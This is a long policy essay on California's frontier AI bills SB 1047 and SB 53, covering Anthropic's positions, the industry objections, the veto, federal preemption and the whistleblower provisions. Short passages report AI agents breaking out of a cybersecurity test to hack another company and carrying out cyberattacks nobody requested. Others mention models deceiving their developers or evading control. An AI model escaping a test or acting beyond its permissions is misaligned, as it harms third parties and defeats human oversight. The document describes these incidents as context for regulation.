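Anthropic's remaining concerns were about enforcement before a harm. The Government Operations Agency would issue voluntary guidance but binding rules for auditors. Auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care, so an auditor might treat the voluntary guidance as the definition of reasonable care and fail a company that had chosen another method. Anthropic did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement, but it was still concerned about the ambiguous wording.

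The company also called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm "a vector for overreach", but it thought the burdens would be manageable if the state used its powers judiciously.

The company also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition. It feared that people would associate preventing catastrophes with "burdensome or illogical rules", and thought the supporters had recognised this danger only very late.

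### Can companies set their own standard?

The obvious objection to Anthropic's proposal is that each company would set the standard it had to meet. In *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, Andrews quotes Bengio as writing that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". Bengio was defending SB 1047 against its opponents in general, but his objection applies especially to Anthropic's plan, under which the state would not assess a company's safety measures until after a catastrophe.

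Anthropic admitted in its August letter that if the law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It wanted a stronger incentive in addition to transparency and suggested several options, including liability, regulating insurance, and creating private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes.

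Liability only partly answers the objection. A weak plan could stay in force for years, and the state would have no power to correct it until people had died or the danger was imminent. Comparing developers' plans also would not help a court if all the plans were weak.

A court can find a company negligent even when its whole industry is equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tug companies did not yet generally supply them. A court could likewise decide that all frontier developers should have been running a test that none of them ran. But judges would likely be reluctant to do so in a field where experts disagree about which tests work.

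### Support for SB 53, without the liability clause

SB 53 adopted most of the first two parts of the 2024 proposal. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, praising it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed no other frontier developer as a supporter.

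SB 53 lacks the third part, which Anthropic had called the core. It does not tie a developer's liability for a catastrophe to the quality of the developer's framework, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, criticised the law for trading away liability provisions. Victims can still sue for negligence, and their lawyers could presumably use a poor framework as evidence. But by Anthropic's reasoning in August 2024, a transparency-based law needed a stronger incentive than SB 53 provides.

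When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and safeguards, and it thought regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed. It also warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models. It did not ask for liability. A year earlier, it had opposed letting a new agency define standards, although it would have let an existing one raise the computing threshold.

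In December 2025 Anthropic was still calling for a federal transparency law that would not lock in particular technical approaches.

### The turn to binding rules in 2026

In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic wrote that a prescriptive framework might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. It noted that such rules often worked in mature industries such as aerospace and car-making.

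Amodei announced the change 22 months later, in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He defended the earlier caution, writing that legislation in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless requirements while missing the most serious risks. But he wrote that the risks were now "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that frontier models posed a real danger to cybersecurity. He wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse a release.

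This reason differed from the one in the forecast. In 2024 the company had said it would wait for best practices to mature, and in 2026 it acted because the danger had become visible. *Advanced AI Framework*, which it published with the essay, acknowledged that evaluating frontier models was still a young discipline and that no mature system of independent evaluation existed. SB 1047's supporters had argued in 2024 that a serious enough danger justified binding duties before the science was settled. Amodei now accepted much of that argument, though he thought 2024 had been too early to apply it.

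The framework in Anthropic (2026) would require the largest developers to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would examine the models and publish its own view of the developer's risk assessment. A government agency could seek penalties, scaled to global revenue, from a company that failed to run required evaluations or report incidents. Unlike SB 53, the framework would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt.

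The framework also included options for blocking dangerous models. Under one, the agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It could do so if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe.

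The suggested safeguards reflected the earlier distrust of officials' judgement. One would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, and another would make it go to court for every remedy. Anthropic left legislators to choose among the safeguards and said they could start with a lighter version.

Axios wrote in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic's proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance.

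### The leaked federal bill

Four months later the company faced the opposite accusation. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), only the Commerce Department could have sought to block a model, and it would have had to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The June framework had not required the risk to be imminent, and on this point the draft was closer to the 2024 letter.

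In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The draft would have let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the June framework had suggested official standards and perhaps licences. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The draft would also have required a court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at Encode, pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

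The draft would also have overridden SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed 13 months earlier. In June, the company had said Congress should override state law only if it enacted federal rules at least as strong as the strongest in the framework.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that the company would revise the section on state laws. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he defended a meaningful burden of proof because officials could abuse the power to halt a model, but he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

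Mowshowitz answered that the government must be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. The June framework had offered a compromise between these views. The agency could impose a temporary remedy in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, but the remedy would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period.

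Cimino's fear of abuse had a recent basis, since in June the federal government had used export controls to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models. Hashim thought the draft came from a company "now focused on protecting itself".

### Regulation in addition to liability

Amodei's proposals continued to expand. In September, after a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made such evaluators one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems' ability to improve themselves, and a slower pace of development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton,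 2026) noted that federal legislation had largely stalled but that its prospects could improve when Democrats took control of Congress in January.

Liability remained part of the plan but was no longer its core. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that companies should pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not shield them. But he rejected the view that liability is "enough alone to ensure safety" and asked for regulation as well.

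## The case against state enforcement on AI developers

Anthropic and Wiener disagreed about how much the state should enforce before harm occurs. Other opponents of SB 1047 did not want California to enforce safety duties on frontier developers at all, or at least not yet. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several trade associations and eight Democratic members of Congress from California.

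Opponents often ran four arguments together: that the risks were hypothetical, that the law should regulate how people use AI and not how developers build it, that liability would stop companies from publishing their models, and that national security is a federal responsibility. These arguments support different conclusions. Someone who accepts only the last should want Congress to pass a law like SB 1047, while someone who accepts the second should oppose such a law whether a state or Congress passes it.

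Some opponents were describing an earlier version of the bill than the one Newsom vetoed. Andreessen Horowitz, Fei-Fei Li and Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote about the July text in the first week of August 2024. OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote after Wiener's amendments of 15 August, so their objections should be judged against the final bill.

### Hypothetical risks

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made this argument with the most care in her letter to Wiener of 7 August, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, while discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people, but she did not claim that an AI catastrophe was impossible. She added that developers had no standardised tests that could show with confidence whether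 a model could cause a critical harm, although the bill based their liability on such tests.

Lofgren and seven colleagues made a similar case to Newsom on 15 August. They called the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Meta had complained in June about "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

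The argument concerns the bill's definition of critical harm, which left out the everyday injuries that worried Lofgren, and its requirement that developers assess a model before release and give it reasonable safeguards. Without a reliable test, neither a developer nor a judge can tell whether the developer has done enough, but the developer still has to pay for the precautions.

On 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Democratic member of Congress from the Bay Area, told the Speaker of the Assembly that the amendments had not solved this problem (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). In a footnote they cited a 2023 analysis suggesting that sudden leaps in language models' abilities can be an illusion created by how researchers score them. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, steady improvement looks like a leap. This matters because supporters of early enforcement feared that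 dangerous abilities would arrive without much warning. Still, a steadily improving model's help with a virus will at some point go from almost useful to useful, and legislators could miss that point too.

The trade associations were less careful. Chamber of Progress (2024), which represents technology companies, said the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction". It later joined a coalition letter, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), which cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and therefore pose no existential threat. That finding has little to do with most of the bill, because a terrorist who wants instructions for making a pathogen doesn't need a model that teaches itself.

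Supporters answered that the Legislature could address present and future risks at once, as it did. Roll Call quoted a lawyer who counted 17 other AI bills that Newsom signed, on subjects such as deepfakes and labelling. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Encode Justice rejected waiting for perfect information and cited a study in which researchers modified GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary hacking abilities. Supporters did not need to show that a catastrophe was close. A later California State Assembly background paper described frontier risks as "speculative and remote" for the moment, but possibly catastrophic.

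Lofgren's complaint about missing standards is stronger than the one about missing evidence of harm. Supporters of a law meant to prevent the first disaster of its kind can't cite earlier victims. But without agreed standards, it is hard to punish a company fairly for taking too few precautions. The lack of standards is a much weaker argument against making companies run tests and publish the results, since standards usually come from such work. Lofgren and Eshoo themselves welcomed the public reporting that the amendments had added.

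### Uses instead of models

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to imagine a law requiring the designer of a powerful engine to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with it. On this view, a model is a component that can help a student revise chemistry or help a criminal make a nerve agent, so the law should punish the person who misuses it.

Opponents object to the bill's rules on harms that a model "enables" when someone else uses it, and to duties that began before training. The March 2024 version went furthest. Chamber of Progress pointed out that it counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. The developer had to rule out such capabilities before training.

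Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that SB 1047 departed from past American practice. Regulators have usually stepped in when a company offers software to consumers, and even the strictest form of product liability applies only to a company that sells or distributes a defective product. SB 1047 applied earlier and covered developers that never sold a model. The firm added that federal law already made it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

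The firm also doubted that the state would learn much from developers' certificates, because lawyers would advise companies to list every risk they could think of and the important ones would get lost. The firm cited research on financial reporting, which found that beyond a certain point more disclosure led analysts to make worse decisions. Wiener soon removed the penalty of perjury, which had made this kind of caution more likely, but companies could still list too many risks in the frameworks and reports that SB 53 requires.

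The engine comparison fits a harsher bill than the one Newsom received. The final text required developers to take reasonable care and did not make them automatically liable for what other people did. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that critical harms included automated phishing campaigns, but did not mention that a cyberattack counted only if it caused at least $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has written widely about AI, argued in an open letter to Li that the bill did not require developers to predict every use of a model, only to take reasonable precautions against a short list of disasters.

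There are also cases where punishing the user would not help. Somebody planning mass murder may not be afraid of prison, and when a model evades its developer's control there may be no user to punish. Lofgren and Eshoo offered a better alternative, which was to have the federal government control the physical tools needed to make weapons. That could work against biological and chemical weapons, because instructions are useless without equipment and materials, but it would do little about cyberattacks, which require only a computer.

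### The open release of model weights

Meta published the weights of its Llama models, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Many startups and university researchers depend on open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that critics feared liability would discourage Meta and others from releasing more of these models.

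That fear had a basis, because under the August text the original developer of an open model stayed responsible for an altered copy unless someone else had spent at least $10 million fine-tuning it. Removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less than that, and the developer can't prevent it once the weights are public.

Suppose two companies train equally capable models that, without safeguards, would give dangerous help with biological weapons. The first company keeps its weights secret, trains the model to refuse such requests and monitors how customers use it. That company might well satisfy the duty of reasonable care. The second company adds the same safeguards but publishes the weights. Because anyone could then remove the safeguards, a court might decide that publishing the weights posed an unreasonable risk, in which case the bill would have banned it.

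Objections also came from outside the large companies. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to legislators jointly with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and EleutherAI, a research group. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that the bill treated open developers as if they should never produce raw materials that somebody might turn into something dangerous. He also said that Mozilla favoured regulating AI.

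Li objected mainly to the shutdown requirement. In *Fortune*, Li (2024) predicted that programmers would be reluctant to build on a model that somebody might later delete, and that students and academics would lose access to models they needed to study. Marcus replied that the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control.

Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the bill's July definition of a shutdown exempted altered copies outside the developer's control, but not the original model. The final bill covered only models that developers directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explained. Li's worry was therefore reasonable in early August but much weaker by September. Lofgren's version, that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could switch off, was doubtful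 from the start, because the developer of a closed model can already withdraw it at any time and plenty of entrepreneurs build on closed models.

Supporters said they wanted to protect open development. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, Wiener pointed to the $10 million rule and to the limits on what developers had to control. These changes helped startups that adapt open models, but they did not resolve the case of the two companies. Supporters would have to defend that result by arguing that if a model is dangerous without its safeguards, publishing it is riskier than keeping it closed, and nobody can take it back.

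Lofgren wrote that the risks of publishing dangerous models might justify the precaution, but that the evidence suggested otherwise. She cited a July 2024 report by the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now. However, that advice concerned the open models available at the time, and SB 1047 was written for models trained with more computing power than any of them.

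Opponents also warned that America would fall behind. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers took the lead in open models anyway. SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or require a shutdown switch, so most of the open-weights objection does not apply to it.

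### A job for the federal government

OpenAI (2024) based its opposition almost entirely on this argument. In a letter of 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, objected that the bill gave the state's Attorney General and a state board responsibility for preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear disasters. The relevant expertise is in federal agencies, and the company feared that states would compete with them for a small number of specialists. It also warned of a "patchwork of state laws". OpenAI would have left the states to deal with matters such as biased hiring, deepfakes and data centre construction.

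This argument has considerable merit. A state lawyer would not normally see classified intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon or which kind of help they lack. The federal government also controls exports and negotiates with other countries, which a state cannot do. Lofgren and Eshoo added that California could not stop a company from publishing a model's weights in another state, after which Californians could download them. They said they had fought to stop Congress from overriding California's privacy and clean air laws, but thought the federal interest in frontier AI was strong enough to make it an exception.

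Andreessen Horowitz went further and called the bill unconstitutional. Courts can strike down a state law if it burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state, and the firm thought the benefits of SB 1047 were "essentially nil". It cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which a majority of Supreme Court justices preserved that test. But the Court in that case upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all of the pork came from farms in other states.

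The firm also argued that the bill would not apply to developers outside California, so companies could escape it by leaving the state. It disputed Wiener's claim that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, because the text did not say so. This argument is hard to reconcile with the constitutional one, because a law that companies can avoid by moving is less of a burden on the rest of the country.

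Companies threatened to leave California. According to The Markup, Google claimed that the bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The best evidence for such warnings came from Europe, where Meta had recently withheld an advanced model because of European rules. Wiener answered with the state's 2018 privacy law, which many in the technology industry had wrongly said would drive companies out of California.

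The supporters' main reply to the federal argument was that SB 1047 would not have prevented Congress from writing something better. *Setting the Record Straight* pointed out that a federal law can override a state law. Wiener said that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since the company objected to who would enforce the safety duties but said little against the duties themselves. According to Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, two former OpenAI employees wrote that the company claimed to do voluntarily most of what the bill required, which made them doubt how strong its commitments were.

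The federal measures OpenAI described were also fragile. OpenAI listed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, companies' voluntary promises, and bills that Congress had not passed. The Republican Party had already promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected two of these four arguments: that there was no problem to solve, and that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He did not discuss open weights.

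Newsom's own objection was to how the bill decided which models to cover. It used training cost and computing power, neither of which measures danger directly. A small model trained on data about viruses might be more dangerous than a huge one that mostly writes emails, but only the huge one would have been covered. Newsom thought this could give the public a "false sense of security".

Newsom also complained that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is close to the industry's argument about uses, but Newsom still wanted the state to act before a major catastrophe. He called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe consequences for bad actors, provided the state based them on evidence about what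 AI systems can do.

The first half of his criticism suggests covering more models, while the second suggests asking less of those already covered. The California Chamber of Commerce had made both complaints three weeks earlier, calling the bill both too broad and too narrow. Most of the industry worried only that it was too broad. Andreessen Horowitz, for instance, warned that the computing power used to train models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, and said that three existing models already exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But none of the three was covered. The firm was comparing the computing power used to train whole models from scratch with a threshold that applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered.

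Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. He argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill that also covered small models. The bill's history gives this suspicion some support, because legislators had already removed a test that would have covered equally capable models trained with less computing power.

The objection still had some substance, because cheap but dangerous models would have stayed outside the law until legislators lowered the cost threshold. But nobody can regulate a model by its actual risk without first finding out what that risk is. A size threshold can be a rough way to decide which developers have to run the tests, even if it is a poor predictor of the results.

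Newsom seems to have come to accept this limitation. SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the computing threshold and adds one based on revenue, so it also misses a dangerous small model from a small company. The thresholds changed much less between the two bills than the developers' duties and the state's powers to enforce them. This suggests that the reasons he gave in 2024 were not the only ones that mattered, or that he minded a crude threshold less when it triggered weaker duties and enforcement.

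### Attempts to override state AI laws since 2025

Lofgren welcomed the veto and said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill*, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, wrote to the bill's congressional critics asking them to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked, including its whistleblower protections (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

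Instead, the main federal efforts of 2025 aimed to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. OpenAI kept asking for national rules, and its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* again argued that consistent federal guidelines would help startups and keep America ahead of China.

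On 11 December 2025, ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same. He thought SB 53 would make a good national standard.

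A newer proposal, the Great American AI Act, is meant to address that criticism. The bipartisan draft would create a federal framework and, for three years after passage, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reported that nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. OpenAI suggested a similar division in 2024, with the federal government responsible for models and the states for many of their uses.

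The draft's effect on California would depend on its final wording. SB 53's duties would probably be at risk because they apply specifically to developers of frontier models, though a court might have to decide whether requiring a company to publish a safety plan counts as regulating development. General laws, such as negligence law and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would presumably survive. The draft could also conflict with AB 1 and with SB 27, a new bill by State Senator Josh Becker that would let California's Office of Emergency Services limit the computing power developers use for frontier research. Three years is slightly longer than the time between the introductions of SB 1047 and AB 1.

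For supporters of SB 1047, temporary preemption would be a reasonable trade only if the federal rules were strong. The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026, which would have overridden SB 53, raised the same issue.

In September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Mission Local contacted the eight members of Congress who had asked for the veto in 2024. Most declined to comment or did not reply. Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret their opposition.

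Khanna said that "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level". He wanted a federal AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding successful behaviour, which he blamed for the incident. His position is consistent with the 2024 argument for federal regulation, but it largely abandons the claim that the risks were hypothetical. His proposal would also go further than SB 1047 in one respect, since that bill did not regulate which training methods developers used. Two years after the veto, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

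## The dispute over whether the whistleblower protections were too broad or too narrow

The dispute over whistleblower protections in the California bills was about which people the law should protect and what they could report. Hardly anyone opposed the protections outright. Even Anthropic, in its critical letter of July 2024, accepted that they "make sense and are common".

Whistleblower protections that are too broad may force a company to answer false alarms or let someone with a grudge disclose its trade secrets. If the protections are too narrow, an employee who knows about a danger may keep quiet. Legislators probably hear more about the first problem, because companies complain loudly about it, while an employee's silence usually leaves no trace.

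### Violations or dangers

Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to protect only employees who reported that a developer had lied about its safety plan or failed to follow it. It feared that broader protections would encourage "spurious" whistleblowing. This matched the limited enforcement it wanted before a harm, except that it would also have let the state act against an imminent, catastrophic risk. If the developer had kept to its plan, the narrowed section would not have protected an employee who warned the Attorney General of such a risk. The state could seldom have used its power to act, because the employees most likely to notice the risk could have lost their jobs for reporting it.

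Wiener's vetoed bill and SB 53 both let at least some employees report a danger that breaks no law. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected to this. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that existing whistleblower laws work because they cover illegal acts, so everybody can tell which reports qualify, whereas researchers may disagree about what is dangerous.

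The associations named two laws that they thought already covered AI safety, but neither would help AI whistleblowers much. Section 6310 of the Labor Code protects workers who complain about unsafe conditions at work, and a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen does not make the workplace unsafe. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 mainly protects employees of listed companies who report fraud, although the letter implied that it protects everyone who reports a danger to the public. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a listed company in 2025.

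Their complaint about vagueness is more reasonable, although federal law has for decades used nearly the same words as SB 53's "specific and substantial danger" to protect government employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that courts have not required a catastrophe before such an employee may speak up. SB 53 also requires that the danger result from a "catastrophic risk". That requirement is unfamiliar, and it makes the protection narrower.

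A false alarm under this clause should also do a company fairly little harm. The report stays out of the public records, and the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless the developer has broken a law. The company might have to explain itself to a state lawyer. But the lack of a clear mandate also means that an accurate report may not achieve much.

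### The threshold of 50 casualties

Critics of SB 53 objected most to its definition of catastrophic risk, under which an employee must foresee a disaster with over 50 casualties or losses above $1 billion to be protected. The Institute for Law & AI called the casualty threshold unprecedented. Read literally, it excludes a warning about 49 deaths, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to one person. The harm must also come from a single incident, so the risk of a model killing hundreds of people in separate incidents might not qualify.

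Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Suppose an employee had seen this coming and OpenAI had broken no rule. SB 53 would have protected the employee for reporting it only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the danger arose from a catastrophic risk. A break-in at one company is serious, but it is hard to connect to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The employee would have had to argue that something much worse could follow, or possibly go without protection.

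Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to "demonstrably prove" the scale of the harm. This overstates the requirement, because an employee needs reasonable cause, not proof, and a catastrophic risk is by definition only a foreseeable and material possibility. Still, few employees will have legal advice when they decide whether to report, and a precise threshold for harm may worry them.

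In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) also criticised the exclusion of lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. She gave the example of atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful and harmed people's health. An employee who feared that a lawful military use of a model would kill bystanders could not use SB 53's danger clause, but could still report a breach of the developer's framework.

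A numerical threshold keeps the Attorney General's staff from reading about every offensive chatbot answer, but the words "specific and substantial" would exclude most of those complaints anyway. Removing the number would therefore probably do developers little harm, and employees would no longer have to make a calculation that even experts can't do reliably.

Wiener told the Public Press that he knew of no earlier law protecting reports of unsafe practices that might be legal. The newspaper replied that federal aviation, motor vehicle and railway laws had done so for years and also protected contractors. It was right about railways, where employees may report a hazardous condition whether or not it breaks a rule. It overstated the protection in aviation, where the main whistleblower law covers only reports of violations of air safety rules. A law limited to violations is much more useful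 in aviation than in AI, because aviation has many more safety rules.

### Does harm have to come first?

The strongest criticism of SB 53 is that it protects employees only after somebody has been hurt. In a table comparing the law with others, the Public Press marked it "Not protected" for whether it applies before harm occurs. Luskin similarly wrote that employees should be able to report concerns before they end in "dramatic occurrences."

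Both seem to have misread the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm, but the fourth, a model's deception of its developer, does not, and Luskin's list left it out. The definition determines which incidents a company must report and which employees count as covered, but it does not limit what those employees can report. A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anything has happened, and any employee can report a breach of the framework even if it has hurt nobody.

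The newspaper's answer about timing contradicts its table, which listed violations of law and predicted catastrophes among the things an employee could report. When the newspaper's reporter asked Wiener whether the protections applied before harm, he sounded unsure but answered correctly: "I think it would be before or after."

The criticism has some merit. An employee may want to report that a company hid an incident from the state, but the Institute for Law & AI explained that hiding most kinds of incident is a violation only if harm has already occurred, because the company had no duty to report them earlier. Abra Ganz, who studies whistleblowing at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, made a related complaint in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. They argued that SB 53 relies on individual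 employees, who risk their livelihoods, to report a concrete danger from a released model, when the company itself should have to report it.

This makes gaps in the employees' protection more serious. If thieves copy a model's weights without hurting anyone, for example, the state may learn of the theft only from an engineer who noticed it, and the engineer's protection depends on whether a court considers them a covered employee.

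### Which employees

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, corporate officer, board member or contractor. According to the Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the protections to employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the change in comments to the newspaper. He said that if the law protected too many people, more people might "take advantage of this in an unfair way". He wanted to protect the public, but he also took seriously the companies' fears about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers drawing them into disputes.

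Those fears are a better reason to limit where employees can take their information than to limit which employees can report. SB 53 already gives no protection to someone who passes secrets to a competitor or a journalist. Since 2016, federal law has also shielded anyone who gives a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. Letting a billing engineer tell the Attorney General about a danger that breaks no law would only slightly increase the risk of a leak from a government office.

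A better argument for the narrow group, noted by the Institute for Law & AI, is that the people who manage these risks are usually the best placed to assess them, so their reports should be better informed. However, a safety team sees only what colleagues show it, and an engineer elsewhere in the company might be the one told to switch off a monitoring system before a launch.

Covering fewer employees also weakens the protection of those who are covered. The institute warned that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous internal report, especially if few employees may use the channel. If only a dozen can use it and two of them knew about the problem, anonymity gives those two little protection.

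The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers and had supported an early draft, called the narrowing "concerning". It argued that the broadest possible definition is always the most protective. That is true, but it doesn't address Gandhi's point that false reports also do harm.

### Contractors and outside testers

Anthropic objected to covering contractors because there could be so many of them. The July text of SB 1047 referred to "any contractor or subcontractor" of a developer, which the company thought could mean "anything from data labelers to food vendors". It estimated that the requirements could reach thousands, and potentially hundreds of thousands, of contract workers. It also noted that California's existing law protects only employees.

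The objection is reasonable about paperwork, since explaining a reporting channel to every caterer and keeping it open to them costs money. But forbidding a developer to punish a caterer for a well-founded warning about a biological weapon costs almost nothing, because caterers would rarely have such a warning to give. The version Newsom vetoed partly met the objection by defining protected contractors as those who helped to assess, manage or address the risk of critical harm.

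Legislators could have used the same compromise in SB 53, since its definition of a covered employee has nearly the same wording, but they removed contractors altogether. The Assembly committee acknowledged that this left "red-teamers or auditors" unprotected. (Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses.) But according to the Public Press, Newsom's expert working group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

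It is still unclear who asked for the cut. The Public Press requested legislative records but received only letters sent to committees, because the Senate Rules Committee withheld direct communications with Wiener's office. Wiener's staff said he had held talks with TechNet, one of the trade associations, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Anthropic had wanted contractors out of the 2024 bill, but the newspaper found no evidence that it made the same request in 2025.

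Ganz and Koch thought the change was especially damaging for organisations that evaluate models. Outside evaluators are under less pressure than employees to approve a launch, but SB 53 does not protect them if they take a concern to the developer's board or to a regulator. A developer can require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids such reports, though a court might refuse to enforce it in an extreme case. Sayidali and colleagues added that a developer can cut off a tester's access to its models.

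Leaving evaluators unprotected is the hardest to defend of the late changes to the whistleblower section. Evaluators already see confidential information under contract, and protection would only have let them take it to officials. Without protection, an evaluator who discovers that a developer has misreported a dangerous test result has a strong commercial reason to say nothing.

### Reasonable cause and good faith

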